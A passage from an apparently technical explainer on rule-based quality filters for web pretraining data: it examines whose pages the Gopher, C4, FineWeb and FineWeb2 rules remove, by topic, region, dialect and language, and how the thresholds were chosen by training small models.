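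Nearly three-quarters of the removed pages fail the length rule. Only about 7.5% of all pages pass the length rule but fail another. Unlike the removal shares in *Olmo 3*, these figures don't depend on which rule runs first.

### Shops, artists and counsellors

| Sorted by | Most removed | Least removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Women's fashion 47%, furniture and jewellery 42%, online shops 40% | Law 19%, personal blogs 19%, insurance and dental care 20% |
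| Role | Jewellery designer 42%, production designer 40%, retoucher 40% | Counsellor 16%, hypnotherapist 16%, atheist 16% |
| Region | Eastern Asia 31%, Southern Asia 30%, South-eastern Asia 29% | Northern Europe 26%, Central Asia 26%, Western Europe 26% |

A third of the women's fashion pages fail the length rule, compared with 13% of the law pages. For the stop-word rule, the shares are 20% and 5%. A law firm explains its services in paragraphs, while a shop lists product names, sizes and prices.

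Many of these sites also communicate mainly through pictures. Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from heavily filtered topics, including fashion and online shops. The pages that language filters scored as less English listed product names or specifications, and the original pages were probably highly visual. Art and photography sites also lose 35% of their pages each.

The 38% rate for illustrators is therefore a share of pages, not of what illustrators write. If a page holds one large drawing and the caption "Heron, ink on paper, 2021", the rules remove only five words, since a text corpus couldn't include the drawing anyway. But the rules would also remove a jeweller's 45-word account of how she sets a stone. The study doesn't assess whether the text on the removed pages was worth keeping, so it can't show how many pages resemble the caption and how many resemble the account.

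The rules also remove slightly fewer pages from people in better-paid roles. The correlation between a role's salary and the share of its pages that survive is 0.21, so salary accounts for about 4% of the variation between roles. The salary figures are American, although the sites come from many countries. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between Gopher removals and an occupation's prestige, whereas all five model-based quality filters they tested favoured prestigious occupations. The salary result may reflect the kind of website each occupation needs, since lawyers' sites rely on text and retouchers' sites on photographs. The study didn't test this explanation for the Gopher rules.

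### Small differences between regions

The share of pages removed varies by 5 percentage points between the most and least filtered regions, but by 28 points between topics. Food and restaurants, the tenth most filtered topic, loses 32% of its pages, slightly more than Eastern Asia does.

Topic also explains part of the regional gap. About 29% of East Asian sites belong to a topic whose typical words are "quality", "equipment" and "production", compared with 2.4% of sites overall. The rules remove 32% of the pages in that topic. If all other East Asian sites had average removal rates, this topic alone would raise the region's rate from about 28% to 29%. Other product topics may account for more of the difference. Lucy and colleagues used regressions to separate the effects of topic and region for the model-based filters, but not for the Gopher rules.

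The study may also understate the effect of place. About a fifth of the country labels give somewhere other than the maker's home or place of business, and random errors of that kind make regions look more alike than they are. The dataset also includes only pages that a language identifier had already given a probability of English above 0.5, so it can't show what happens to English pages that score lower, for instance because they mix two languages.

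Removal rates seem to vary more by region under language filters than under the Gopher rules. CLD2, one of the language filters the team tested, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. For the Gopher rules, the ratio is about 1.2. But the team tested each filter alone, and a real pipeline runs several in a row. If the language filter has already removed many of a region's product lists, the Gopher rules will remove fewer of its remaining pages.

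### Organisations lose more pages than individuals

The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors and tend to avoid colloquial language.

The repetition rules account for the largest part of the difference, catching 14.1% of organisations' pages and 11.3% of individuals'. This is partly because organisations run most of the shops and product sites, but even within the same topic, their pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer stop words and more "words" that contain no letters. Individuals' pages fail more often only on the rules for symbols and for lines that end in an ellipsis, possibly because individuals use more hashtags and let more sentences trail off.

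This result is good evidence against the idea that the Gopher rules favour companies over private people. But the individuals in the study all have their own website with a page about themselves. Most people who write online use forums and social media, and the study provides little evidence about them. It also didn't test C4's terminal punctuation rule, which removes much more informal writing than any of the Gopher rules, so individuals might well lose more text than organisations under that rule.

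### C4's blocklist

According to Dodge and colleagues, C4's blocklist was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. They compared C4 with their copy built without the list, so they could examine exactly the pages the list removes.

They first sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. Some of the remaining clusters contained hate speech, but the list clearly removed a lot of text unrelated to its purpose.

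The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "Muslim", "women" and "gay", and measured how strongly each goes with removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) ÷ ( P(term) × P(removal) ) ]

P(term) is the share of pages that contain the term, and P(removal) is the share that the blocklist deletes. A value of 0 means the blocklist is no more likely to delete pages with the term than other pages. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, with "lesbian" and "gay" at the top. "Heterosexual" came next, which suggests the list removes discussion of sexuality in general.

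Dodge and colleagues also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay" (the paper's wording is ambiguous, but its percentages fit 50 of each). They judged 22% of the first group and 36% of the second to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including discussions of same-sex marriage and dating. Most pages in both groups were therefore the kind of text the list was meant to catch. Because the samples are small, each percentage could be off by about a dozen points.

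Finally, the team looked at dialect. They couldn't know who had written each page, so they used a model to label each page with its most likely dialect. The model was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and links word use to census figures on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for other English.

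Mentioning a group does not carry the same risk of removal as writing in its dialect. "Black" and "African American" rank near the bottom of the 22 identity terms, so an essay about African American history in standard English is much less likely to be removed than a page that the model labels as African American English.

### How good are the dialect labels?

Later work casts doubt on the size of the dialect figures. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same model to find African American English in 12 corpora, then asked three native speakers to check 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more.

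The model's labels were therefore least reliable where its confidence scores were highest. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Part of the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported must come from pages that contain no African American English.

But other results support the direction of the finding. Deas and colleagues ran a second program that looks for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every feature was rarer with the blocklist than without it. The blocklist also reduced the number of pages labelled as the dialect from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, which is close to the earlier result. It removes only about 7.6% of all pages.

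The list reduced the share of offensive text, but it missed words with altered spellings or asterisks. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts still in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, although they often disagreed about individual texts.

### Do newer audits test the rules of form?

Newer audits have examined blocklists and trained classifiers separately. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured how often seven filters remove mentions of well-known people. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Two quality classifiers had the opposite bias, with one removing 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. A bias found in one kind of filter therefore may not appear in another.

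In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Both rates are high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they judged, but the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

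None of these audits measures whose writing the rules of form affect. Stranisci and colleagues applied such rules first, removing pages with too few sentences or sentences that were too short on average, and examined only the pages that remained. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, all of them trained models rather than rules, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English.

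The blocklist results can't fill this gap because the blocklist and the line rules can remove different text. The sentence "The clinic teaches sex education to teenagers every Thursday." passes C4's line rules, but the blocklist deletes the whole page because it contains the word "sex". The forum reply about the sewing machine in the previous section contains no listed word, but the terminal punctuation rule deletes every line of it.

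The grammar of African American English has little effect on whether a page passes the Gopher rules. Leaving out "is" doesn't affect the stop-word rule, because "is" isn't one of the eight stop words. "Be" is one of them, so a sentence such as "He be driving" helps a page pass. Spellings such as "dat" and "wit" don't count as stop words, but a page needs only two of the eight.

Length, punctuation and repetition are more likely to matter. Deas and colleagues collected tweets in the dialect that average about 20 words, and a tweet of that length would fail the 50-word minimum on a page of its own. About 12% of the C4 pages labelled as being in the dialect share long runs of words with hip hop lyrics, and songs with a chorus often fail the repetition rules. Both effects would come from where people use the dialect rather than from the dialect itself, so tweets and lyrics in other kinds of English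 would fail too.

Comparing corpora doesn't answer the question either. Pages labelled as African American English make up 0.11% of C4 without its blocklist and 0.12% of RefinedWeb, which uses the Gopher rules. The share is 0.18% in RedPajama-V2, which is lightly filtered, but the margin of error is 0.09 percentage points. A direct test would be to have native speakers label a sample of pages from the uncleaned version of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published, then count how many each rule removes.

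## What happens when the rules are applied to other languages?

The regional gaps in the previous section were small, but Lucy and colleagues studied only pages in English. In other languages, the same rules can delete almost every page of ordinary prose, because they depend on features of English that those languages lack.

| Rule | Feature of English it depends on | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
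| At least 50 words a page, or five a line | Spaces separate words | Thai, Chinese |
| Mean word length of 3 to 10 | Words average about five letters | Chinese, some German pages |
| Limits on symbols per word | Spaces separate words | Thai, Chinese |
| Limits on repeated word sequences | Spaces separate words | Thai, Chinese |
| Terminal punctuation | Sentences end in Latin marks | Thai, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic questions |
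| Two of eight stop words | The list is English | Every other language |
| Policy notices | The phrases are English | Every other language |

The last rule keeps too much text. A cookie notice in Hindi doesn't contain the words "use cookies", so the rule doesn't remove it. Some other rules work in other languages with little change, since a page in any language can consist of bullets or repeat the same line.

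C4's English test would reject all the pages below, so the examples assume that a builder has replaced it with a test for the target language and changed nothing else.

### A Thai paragraph

Thai writers don't put spaces between words. They use a space roughly where an English writer would use a comma or a full stop, and they normally end a sentence without any mark. Here is an invented paragraph about cooking rice:

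```
ก่อนหุงข้าวให้ล้างข้าวสองครั้งแล้วเทน้ำทิ้ง ใส่น้ำให้สูงกว่าข้าวหนึ่งข้อนิ้ว จากนั้นปิดฝาแล้วรอจนข้าวสุก
```

It means: "Before cooking the rice, wash it twice and pour the water away. Add water until it stands one finger joint above the rice. Then put on the lid and wait until the rice is cooked."

A program that splits text at spaces counts three words in this Thai paragraph, with 43, 32 and 27 characters, while a Thai reader would count about 30 words. This table shows the results for a page of ten such paragraphs.

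| Measurement | Split at spaces | Split into Thai words | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 30 | 300 | At least 50 |
| Mean word length | 34 | 3.4 | 3 to 10 |
| English stop words | 0 | 0 | At least 2 |
| Lines with terminal punctuation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | C4 deletes the others |

With 20 paragraphs, the page would pass the length rule, but the extra text wouldn't lower its mean word length. A hashtag after every paragraph would also break the symbol limit, because the page would have one hash sign for every four "words", a ratio of 0.25. If the builder dropped only the terminal punctuation rule, C4's five-word minimum would still delete the same lines, since each has three "words".

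A word splitter, which uses a dictionary or a trained model to find the boundaries between words, corrects the first two measurements. Even then, the mean word length of 3.4 is close to the lower limit, so a page with slightly shorter words would fail. Of the other two rules, one needs a list of Thai stop words and the other needs a different way of recognising prose.

### Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and German

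Chinese text fails the word-length rule with or without a word splitter. The sentence 我们昨天在河边看到一只白鹭。 ("Yesterday we saw an egret by the river") counts as one word of 13 characters without a splitter, which is too long, but a splitter divides it into eight words averaging 1.6 characters, which is too short. The terminal punctuation rule also deletes the line, because the Chinese full stop is a different character from the Latin one.

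Hindi has spaces between words, so the rules that count words still work. But most Hindi sentences end in a vertical stroke (।), while questions and exclamations end in the same marks as in English. C4's end-punctuation rule would therefore reduce a Hindi article to the paragraphs that end in a question, an exclamation or a quotation.

Arabic uses the Latin full stop, but its question mark faces the other way (؟), so C4 would keep only the answers on a page of questions and answers. Arabic also attaches "and" and "the" to the next word, so "and the house" is the single word والبيت. A program that looks for whole words can't find either of them, even with a translated version of Gopher's stop-word list.

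German joins nouns into single words. "Krankenversicherungsbeitrag" has 27 letters, as many as its three-word English equivalent, "health insurance contribution". Ordinary German prose stays below the maximum mean word length of 10 characters because it contains many short words, but an insurer's list of forms might exceed it. German also capitalises every noun, so its sentences come closer than English ones to the limit in one of the MADLAD rules. As Albalak and colleagues describe it, that rule marks a sentence if it has at least 12 tokens and more than half of them start with a capital letter. Thai, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic have no capitals, so the rule never marks text in those scripts.

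### Multilingual C4

*mT5* (2020), which presents a multilingual version of T5, describes the first large adaptation of the C4 rules to other languages. Its corpus covers 101 languages and comes from 71 monthly crawls. *mT5* drops the terminal punctuation rule, the hardest to apply to other languages, because many don't use English punctuation marks. Instead, it keeps a page only if at least three of the page's lines have 200 or more characters. It still removes duplicate lines and pages with listed bad words.

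The new rule works without a word splitter or a list of punctuation marks, but it accepts or rejects whole pages, so menus can remain on pages that pass. It also favours long paragraphs. The plumber's page would fail even though its prose is fine, because its two paragraphs have about 150 characters each.

The number of words that fit in a given number of characters also depends on the script. In English, 200 characters hold about 33 words. In Chinese, they hold about 125, at 1.6 characters a word as in the sentence about the egret. A Chinese page therefore needs paragraphs with nearly four times as many words to pass.

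### Mangosteen's rules for Thai

By contrast, *Mangosteen* uses rules rewritten by hand for one language, Thai. Its builders started from the C4 and Gopher rules in the Dolma toolkit and examined 200,000 Thai pages from Common Crawl.

| Rule | English version | Mangosteen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum page length | 50 words | 200 words |
| Maximum page length | 100,000 words | Unchanged |
| Letters | At least 80% of words contain a letter | At least 80% of characters are Thai consonants |
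| Stop words | English list | Thai list |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | At most 30% | Unchanged |
| Cut-off text | No rule | Delete pages with phrases such as "read more" |
| Terminal punctuation | Delete other lines | Dropped |
| Offensive words | English list | Thai list, applied after word splitting |
| Unreadable characters | No rule | Remove the symbol that stands for them |

The consonant rule, as the paper words it, would delete ordinary Thai. It requires at least 80% of characters to be consonants, but Thai vowels and tone marks are characters too, and only 57 of the 102 characters in the rice paragraph (56%) are consonants. The builders probably kept Gopher's rule and required 80% of *words* to contain a Thai consonant, but anyone who implemented the rule from the paper would get an almost empty corpus.

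The higher minimum length is more than a conversion from English to Thai words. The rice paragraph has about 30 words in Thai and 35 in English, so 200 Thai words are roughly 230 English ones. The team chose the limit because most of the shorter pages in its sample were of poor quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites. Before setting the minimum at 200, it also measured perplexity with a Thai language model and found that the mean and median were both lower with a minimum of 171 words than with 50.

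Lower perplexity on longer pages is weak evidence that short Thai pages are bad, because a longer page gives a model more context for its predictions, which tends to lower perplexity whatever the quality of the text. The pipeline also has separate classifiers that could remove adult and gambling pages without deleting a good 150-word news item.

The C4 and Gopher rules removed 80% of the 175 million pages that had passed the Thai language test, leaving 35.6 million. The team trained small models of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from each stage and tested them on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. The average score rose from 9.2 before the rules to 17.6 after them.

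The size of that gain is uncertain. Deduplication then lowered the score to 12.3, and the content filters raised it to 17.8, although they removed only about 3% of the remaining pages. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to explain a gain of more than five points, so chance probably affects these scores a lot. On a second Thai benchmark the rules raised the average only from 2.1 to 2.5. The experiment also tested all the rules together, so it can't show whether the 200-word minimum helped.

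### FineWeb2's thresholds for each language

Rewriting rules by hand is impractical for a thousand languages, so *FineWeb2* describes a pipeline that calculates them. The pipeline starts with the roughly 60% of pages that FineWeb's English test rejected and sorts them by language.

The team collected word splitters for languages that had one. For other languages, it used the splitter for a related language, such as the Italian one for Sicilian. If no related language was suitable, it used a general splitter for Latin or Cyrillic script, or one from another language with the same script.

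The team chose stop words for each language by counting the words in its Wikipedia and keeping every word above a set frequency. It didn't use a fixed number of words because some languages have several common words where others have one. German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has "the". The team removed numbers and symbols from the list, and lowered the required frequency if fewer than eight words remained. This method doesn't reproduce Gopher's list when applied to English, so DeepMind evidently chose its eight words some other way.

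The method went wrong for Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little text online. After the language test and the stop-word rule, the supposed Dagbani corpus still held 2 terabytes, most of it English and German. The Dagbani Wikipedia contains articles copied from English for later translation, so English words ended up in the stop-word list and English pages passed the rule. The team then removed reference sections, articles in the wrong script and articles that were probably English, and recounted the words to make a new list. With that list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

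Several of Gopher's thresholds stay the same in every language, including the 50-word minimum and the limits on symbols and bullets, which makes the filtering somewhat uneven. For example, Turkish puts "from our houses" into one word, "evlerimizden", so a Turkish page needs more content than an English one to reach 50 words.

The team calculated new limits for word length, words without letters, most kinds of repetition, and two FineWeb rules on line endings and line breaks. It compared five methods of calculating these limits. To see how the methods differ, suppose that mean word length averages 5 letters across English pages, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and 6 letters across German pages, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose also that the medians equal the averages.

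| Method | How it sets the threshold | German maximum |
|---|---|---|
| English | Keep the English number | 10 |
| MeanStd | Go the same number of standard deviations from the average | 6 + 5 × 1.2 = 12 |
| MedianRatio | Multiply by the ratio of the medians | 10 × 6 ÷ 5 = 12 |
| Quantile | Remove the same share as the English limit removes in English | Depends on the pages |
| 10Tail | Remove exactly 10% of the reference text | Depends on the pages |

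Each method except the first needs statistics from a reference text. The team tried both Wikipedia and its own Common Crawl web pages.

### How well do the calculated thresholds work?

To choose between the methods, the team trained 207 models of 1.46 billion parameters, each on 29 billion tokens in one language. The nine test languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each group of rules, the team ranked the methods in every language and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

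| Rules | Rank without filtering | Best method | Its rank | Data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's own rules | 7.00 | 10Tail, Wikipedia | 3.00 | 40% |
| Gopher quality | 6.33 | Quantile, Wikipedia | 3.22 | 47% |
| Gopher repetition | 6.22 | MeanStd, Common Crawl | 2.22 | 26% |

The removal shares are averages across languages, and *FineWeb2* doesn't specify whether they count pages or tokens.

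In the test of the repetition rules, the English thresholds ranked 4.22 and removed 26% of the data. The winning method removed almost the same share, so its better rank must come from removing different text. The team didn't train models with the English thresholds for the other two groups of rules. It skipped any method that removed nothing, or in which a single rule removed more than 75% of the data in at least one language.

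An average rank can hide a method that does badly in one language, and it doesn't measure how far apart the methods are. The team also trained larger runs of 350 billion tokens and reported scores for six languages before and after filtering with the chosen thresholds. A score of 0 again means the model did no better than guessing.

| Language | Before the rules | After the rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
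| French | 18.0 | 21.9 | 3.9 |
| Russian | 20.1 | 22.3 | 2.2 |
| Arabic | 22.1 | 24.2 | 2.1 |
| Chinese | 20.9 | 22.5 | 1.6 |
| Turkish | 19.3 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| Thai | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |

The rules helped in all six languages. The gains were largest for French and smallest for Thai, which would make sense if rules designed for English work best on similar languages. But each language has its own set of benchmarks, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

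Nearly all of the Thai gain came from a translated version of HellaSwag. Thai general knowledge scores barely changed, and reading comprehension scores fell from 17.0 to 16.2. Turkish reading comprehension scores also fell, from 17.8 to 15.5.

FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, including five that the team hadn't used to design the pipeline. This is good evidence for the whole pipeline, which includes a language test and deduplication as well as the filter rules. Some corpora built for a single language did better than FineWeb2.

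Mangosteen directly compares its rules with FineWeb2's for Thai. It ran its pipeline on FineWeb2's Thai pages, and its C4 and Gopher rules removed another 47% of them. After the full pipeline, the score rose from 11.3 to 15.7 on SEA-HELM but slipped from 2.55 to 2.49 on a second Thai benchmark. The SEA-HELM gain is no larger than the swings in Mangosteen's other experiment, so it isn't clear which set of rules is better. Mangosteen also found gambling sites in FineWeb2's Thai text. Such pages can be long and well formed, so adjusting length or punctuation thresholds wouldn't reliably catch them.

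### Removal shares in single-language corpora

Builders of other single-language corpora have also reported how much their filters remove, but they count different things.

Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, applied FineWeb2's Portuguese thresholds to pages from Portugal's national web archive. On a test collection, 19% more pages survived when they first deleted very short lines and lines repeated within a page. Otherwise, the rules could discard an entire good text because of the clutter around it.

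*From Data to Device* adjusted the word-length limits for German and replaced the English stop words. It also trained one model on the text its filters kept and another on the text they rejected. The model trained on rejected text scored lower on German benchmarks, so the filters did separate better text from worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the German limits did this better than the English ones would have.

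In *DunbaaBERT*, Maab, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) scored each line of Urdu data by its similarity to Urdu Wikipedia, then subtracted penalties for surface features such as short length and a high share of Latin letters or digits. They applied this filter only to an extra collection of text that they considered noisy, and set the threshold low to remove only clear outliers.

| Corpus | What the share covers | Before | After | Removed |
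|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangosteen, Thai | C4 and Gopher rules | 175 million pages | 35.6 million | 80% |
| Fine PT-PT Web | Rules and language test | 1.65 billion pages | 731 million | 56% |
| From Data to Device, German | All filters and deduplication | 4.83 trillion words | 0.94 trillion | 81% |
| DunbaaBERT, Urdu | Score for similarity and surface form | 18.6 million lines | 17.2 million | 7% |

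The German share includes duplicates, and the Urdu share covers lines from a collection of translated sentences instead of raw web pages. These figures therefore don't show that Thai pages are worse than Portuguese ones, or that Urdu text is unusually clean.

### Wikipedia as the standard

Thresholds based on Wikipedia favour text that looks like Wikipedia, with paragraphs and punctuated sentences, which forum posts often lack. The 10Tail method sets each limit so that a tenth of the reference text fails. With Wikipedia as the reference, FineWeb's rules removed 40% of the web data on average. Much of that must be junk, but the same limits will also remove chat, verse and lists more often than encyclopedia articles. The loss wouldn't show up in FineWeb2's benchmarks, which the team acknowledges don't measure diversity.

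The Urdu filter has a similar effect because it heavily penalizes lines in Latin letters, which Maab and colleagues note people often use for informal Urdu online. These penalties suit a model of standard Urdu, but applying the filter to the whole web would remove much everyday writing.

Using web pages as the reference avoids Wikipedia's style, but the statistics include the junk the rules are supposed to remove. For small languages, the statistics may also come from text in the wrong language, as they would have for Dagbani.

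Most languages have too little text to test any of these choices by training models. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 203 have at least 10,000 pages. At 1,000 tokens a page, 10,000 pages make 10 million tokens, while FineWeb2's small test models were each trained on 29 billion. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the pages come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, so limits set from Wikipedia's statistics are mostly applied to Wikipedia and scripture.

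For some of these languages, mislabelled pages are currently a bigger problem than thresholds. Native speakers checked 2,000 pages each that the pipeline had labelled as Gilaki (a language of northern Iran), Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic. Only 2.1% of the Gilaki pages and 1.8% of the Moroccan Arabic pages were in the right language, compared with 69% of the Bavarian ones. The team then required each page to contain a word that is common in the language and rare elsewhere, or to have a web address that points to the language. This raised the shares to 27% for Gilaki, 95% for Bavarian and 4% for Moroccan Arabic.

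## How are thresholds chosen by training small models?

FineWeb chose thresholds for its English filters by training a small model on each version of the data and comparing the scores. Penedo and colleagues wanted a firmer basis for filter rules than the judgement behind Gopher's round numbers. They measured a better and a worse body of web text, used the differences to pick candidate thresholds, and tested each one by training models. FineWeb2 later used the same kind of test to choose thresholds for other languages.

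### Two versions of one crawl

Penedo and colleagues got their two bodies of text from a failed experiment. They had tried to remove duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, working backwards from the newest. A page from an old crawl stayed only if no later crawl contained a similar one. In the oldest crawls, this removed up to 90% of the text.

The team then trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the process kept from a late-2013 crawl, and another on text it removed from the same crawl. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text also looked worse to human readers, with more advertising, keyword lists and broken formatting. Apparently, text that reappears in later crawls tends to be better than text that doesn't.

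For the "high-quality" set, the team took the 2013 crawl with duplicates removed only within that crawl. The "low-quality" set was the text from the 2013 crawl that had no duplicate in any later crawl. Nobody graded individual pages. The two sets also overlap, because most of the low-quality text should also be in the high-quality set, mixed with a much larger amount of other text. Some of the low-quality pages may be from hobby sites that closed, and a reader might have wanted to keep them.

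### From statistics to candidate thresholds

The team calculated more than 50 statistics on both sets, such as the number of lines, the average word length and several measures of repetition. A longer account on the web, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, adds that the team also used a 2015 crawl, and that it looked for statistics with a large Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This is the average distance that the values in one set would have to move to match the values in the other:

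W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F(x) and G(x) are the shares of pages in each set with a value of at most x. If every page in the worse set had lines two words shorter than a matching page in the better set, the distance would be two words. Ratios can differ by at most 1, while line counts can differ by hundreds, so distances for different statistics are comparable only after the statistics are put on a common scale.

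For each promising statistic, the team drew a histogram of both sets and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. The worse set had many more pages where less than 12% of lines ended in punctuation, so 12% became a candidate threshold.

A histogram doesn't show why a page has a low value. Suppose 15% of the worse set and 6% of the better set fall below 0.12. A threshold of 0.12 would remove a much larger share of the worse set, but it would also remove that 6% of the better set, whether those pages are menus or poems. Hugging Face reports that the text removed by this rule contained more short lists and boilerplate such as "Home" and "Sign up".

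This process produced 16 candidates according to the paper, or 17 according to the web account.

### The training runs

To test a candidate filter, Penedo and colleagues applied it to a crawl from April 2019 and trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of the filtered text. They trained two models for each version of the data, with different random samples of text and different random initial weights, and averaged their scores.

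The team tested the models on eight benchmarks. CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande test everyday reasoning, ARC and OpenBookQA test school science, and MMLU contains exam questions. The team cut the longer benchmarks to 1,000 questions each to save time.

At the speed of the standard training run in the first section, one of these models takes about 190 hours to train on an H100 chip. Training two models for each of 16 candidates would take about 6,000 hours. A company can afford that, but the expense explains why the team didn't train ten models per candidate.

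All the candidate runs used the April 2019 crawl, so a threshold that helped there may help less on another crawl. Hugging Face trained two models on each of the 96 crawls and found that some gave far worse results than others, for reasons the team couldn't identify.

### Testing the C4 rules

Before testing its own candidate rules, the team tested C4's. The team's data had caught up with RefinedWeb by then, but C4 still did better on some benchmarks, especially HellaSwag. The team used the April 2019 crawl for this test because C4 came from it. It had already applied the Gopher rules to this data and deduplicated it.

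| C4 rules applied | Tokens removed | Result on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | Small gain |
| Word length | 4.3% | Small gain |
| Terminal punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| All except terminal punctuation | About 7% | Larger gain than terminal punctuation alone |
| All | At least 30% | Matches C4 |

The name of the word-length rule is ambiguous, since C4 has both a maximum word length and a minimum number of words per line. It probably refers to the minimum, because hardly any lines contain a word over the maximum length.

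Penedo and colleagues kept all the rules except the terminal punctuation rule, which they dropped because it removed too much text. The other rules together gave a larger gain than that rule alone and removed about a quarter as much text.

But the full set did better still. In *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, a user called bpwl0121 asked the team why it hadn't used the full set. A team member replied that FineWeb's own punctuation rule removed less text than C4's and scored higher, at 0.428 compared with 0.425, averaged over the last three measurements in training.

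FineWeb's rule keeps or removes whole pages, requiring about 12% of a page's lines to end in punctuation, so it differs from C4's rule in more than strictness. If a fifth of a page's lines end in punctuation, C4 keeps only those lines, while FineWeb keeps the whole page, including any menu. In the tests, C4's rule removed about 30% of the tokens and FineWeb's removed 10.14%.

The gap between 0.428 and 0.425 is 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to show that FineWeb's rule produces better models. FineWeb's rule is still preferable because the C4 rule removes three times as much text with no visible benefit over FineWeb's.

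### The 16 candidates

The paper's appendix gives every candidate's average score over the eight benchmarks. This table keeps the original order and spells out the names of the statistics.

| Statistic | Page stays if | Average score | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | ≥ 0.12 | 42.85 | 10.14% |
| Share of characters in duplicated lines | ≤ 0.01 | 42.78 | 12.47% |
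| Share of lines ending in punctuation | ≥ 0.12 or exactly 0 | 42.72 | 5.82% |
| Share of lines under 30 characters | ≤ 0.67 | 42.65 | 3.37% |
| Share of lines with at most three words | ≤ 0.49 | 42.61 | 2.51% |
| Duplicated sequences of 5 to 10 words | ≤ 0.1 falling to 0.05 | 42.60 | 10.92% |
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | ≥ 0.08 or exactly 0 | 42.59 | 3.42% |
| Most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | ≤ 0.13, 0.087, 0.079 | 42.58 | 56.71% |
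| Share of lines under 30 characters | ≤ 0.69 | 42.58 | 3.73% |
| Average words per line | ≥ 7 | 42.56 | 2.32% |
| Share of lines under 30 characters | ≤ 0.5 | 42.53 | 11.17% |
| Average words per line | ≥ 5 | 42.39 | 0.83% |
| Average words per line | ≥ 9 | 42.27 | 4.47% |
| Average line length, "0.5 sampling" | ≥ 56 | 42.93 | 3.24% |
| Average line length | ≥ 56 | 42.12 | 6.48% |
| Average line length, "0.5 sampling" | ≥ 40 | 42.03 | 1.50% |

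The team kept the rules in the first, second and fourth rows. If the 42.93 near the bottom is left out, these are the best three that use different statistics, because the third row is a variant of the first. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by "about 1%". The table has no row for the unfiltered data, so it isn't clear whether that means one percentage point or 1% of the score, which would be only 0.4 points.

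The rule with the highest listed score, 42.93, appears to have beaten all three winners, but Penedo and colleagues didn't choose it and don't explain why. The score is probably a misprint. The other 15 rows are sorted from highest to lowest score, and this row is between 42.27 and 42.12. A score of 42.23 or 42.13 would fit there and differs from 42.93 by one digit.

The neighbouring rows support this. "0.5 sampling" seems to mean deleting a random half of the pages that fail, because the sampled version removes 3.24% of the tokens, half of the 6.48% that the full rule removes. If 42.93 were correct, deleting half of the failing pages would give the best result in the table and deleting all of them would give nearly the worst. The other rule with sampling also came last.

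The variant in the third row exempts pages on which no line ends in punctuation. It scored 0.13 points less than the winner and removed 5.82% of the tokens instead of 10.14%. If the tested crawl is typical, the 4.32% difference would amount to about 800 billion tokens across FineWeb. It includes the forum reply about the sewing machine and many menus.

The team had justified its punctuation rule partly on the grounds that it removes less than C4's. The same reasoning favours the variant, which nearly halves the loss and gives up only 0.13 points. However, the variant would keep a 20-line poem with no full stops but delete the same poem if the poet added one at the end, because the share would rise from 0 to 0.05.

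The paper's main text gives the limit for duplicated lines as 0.1, but its table gives 0.01. *FineWeb2* also lists 0.1. On a 1,000-word page, a limit of 0.1 allows about 100 repeated words, while 0.01 allows only one repeated line of about ten words.

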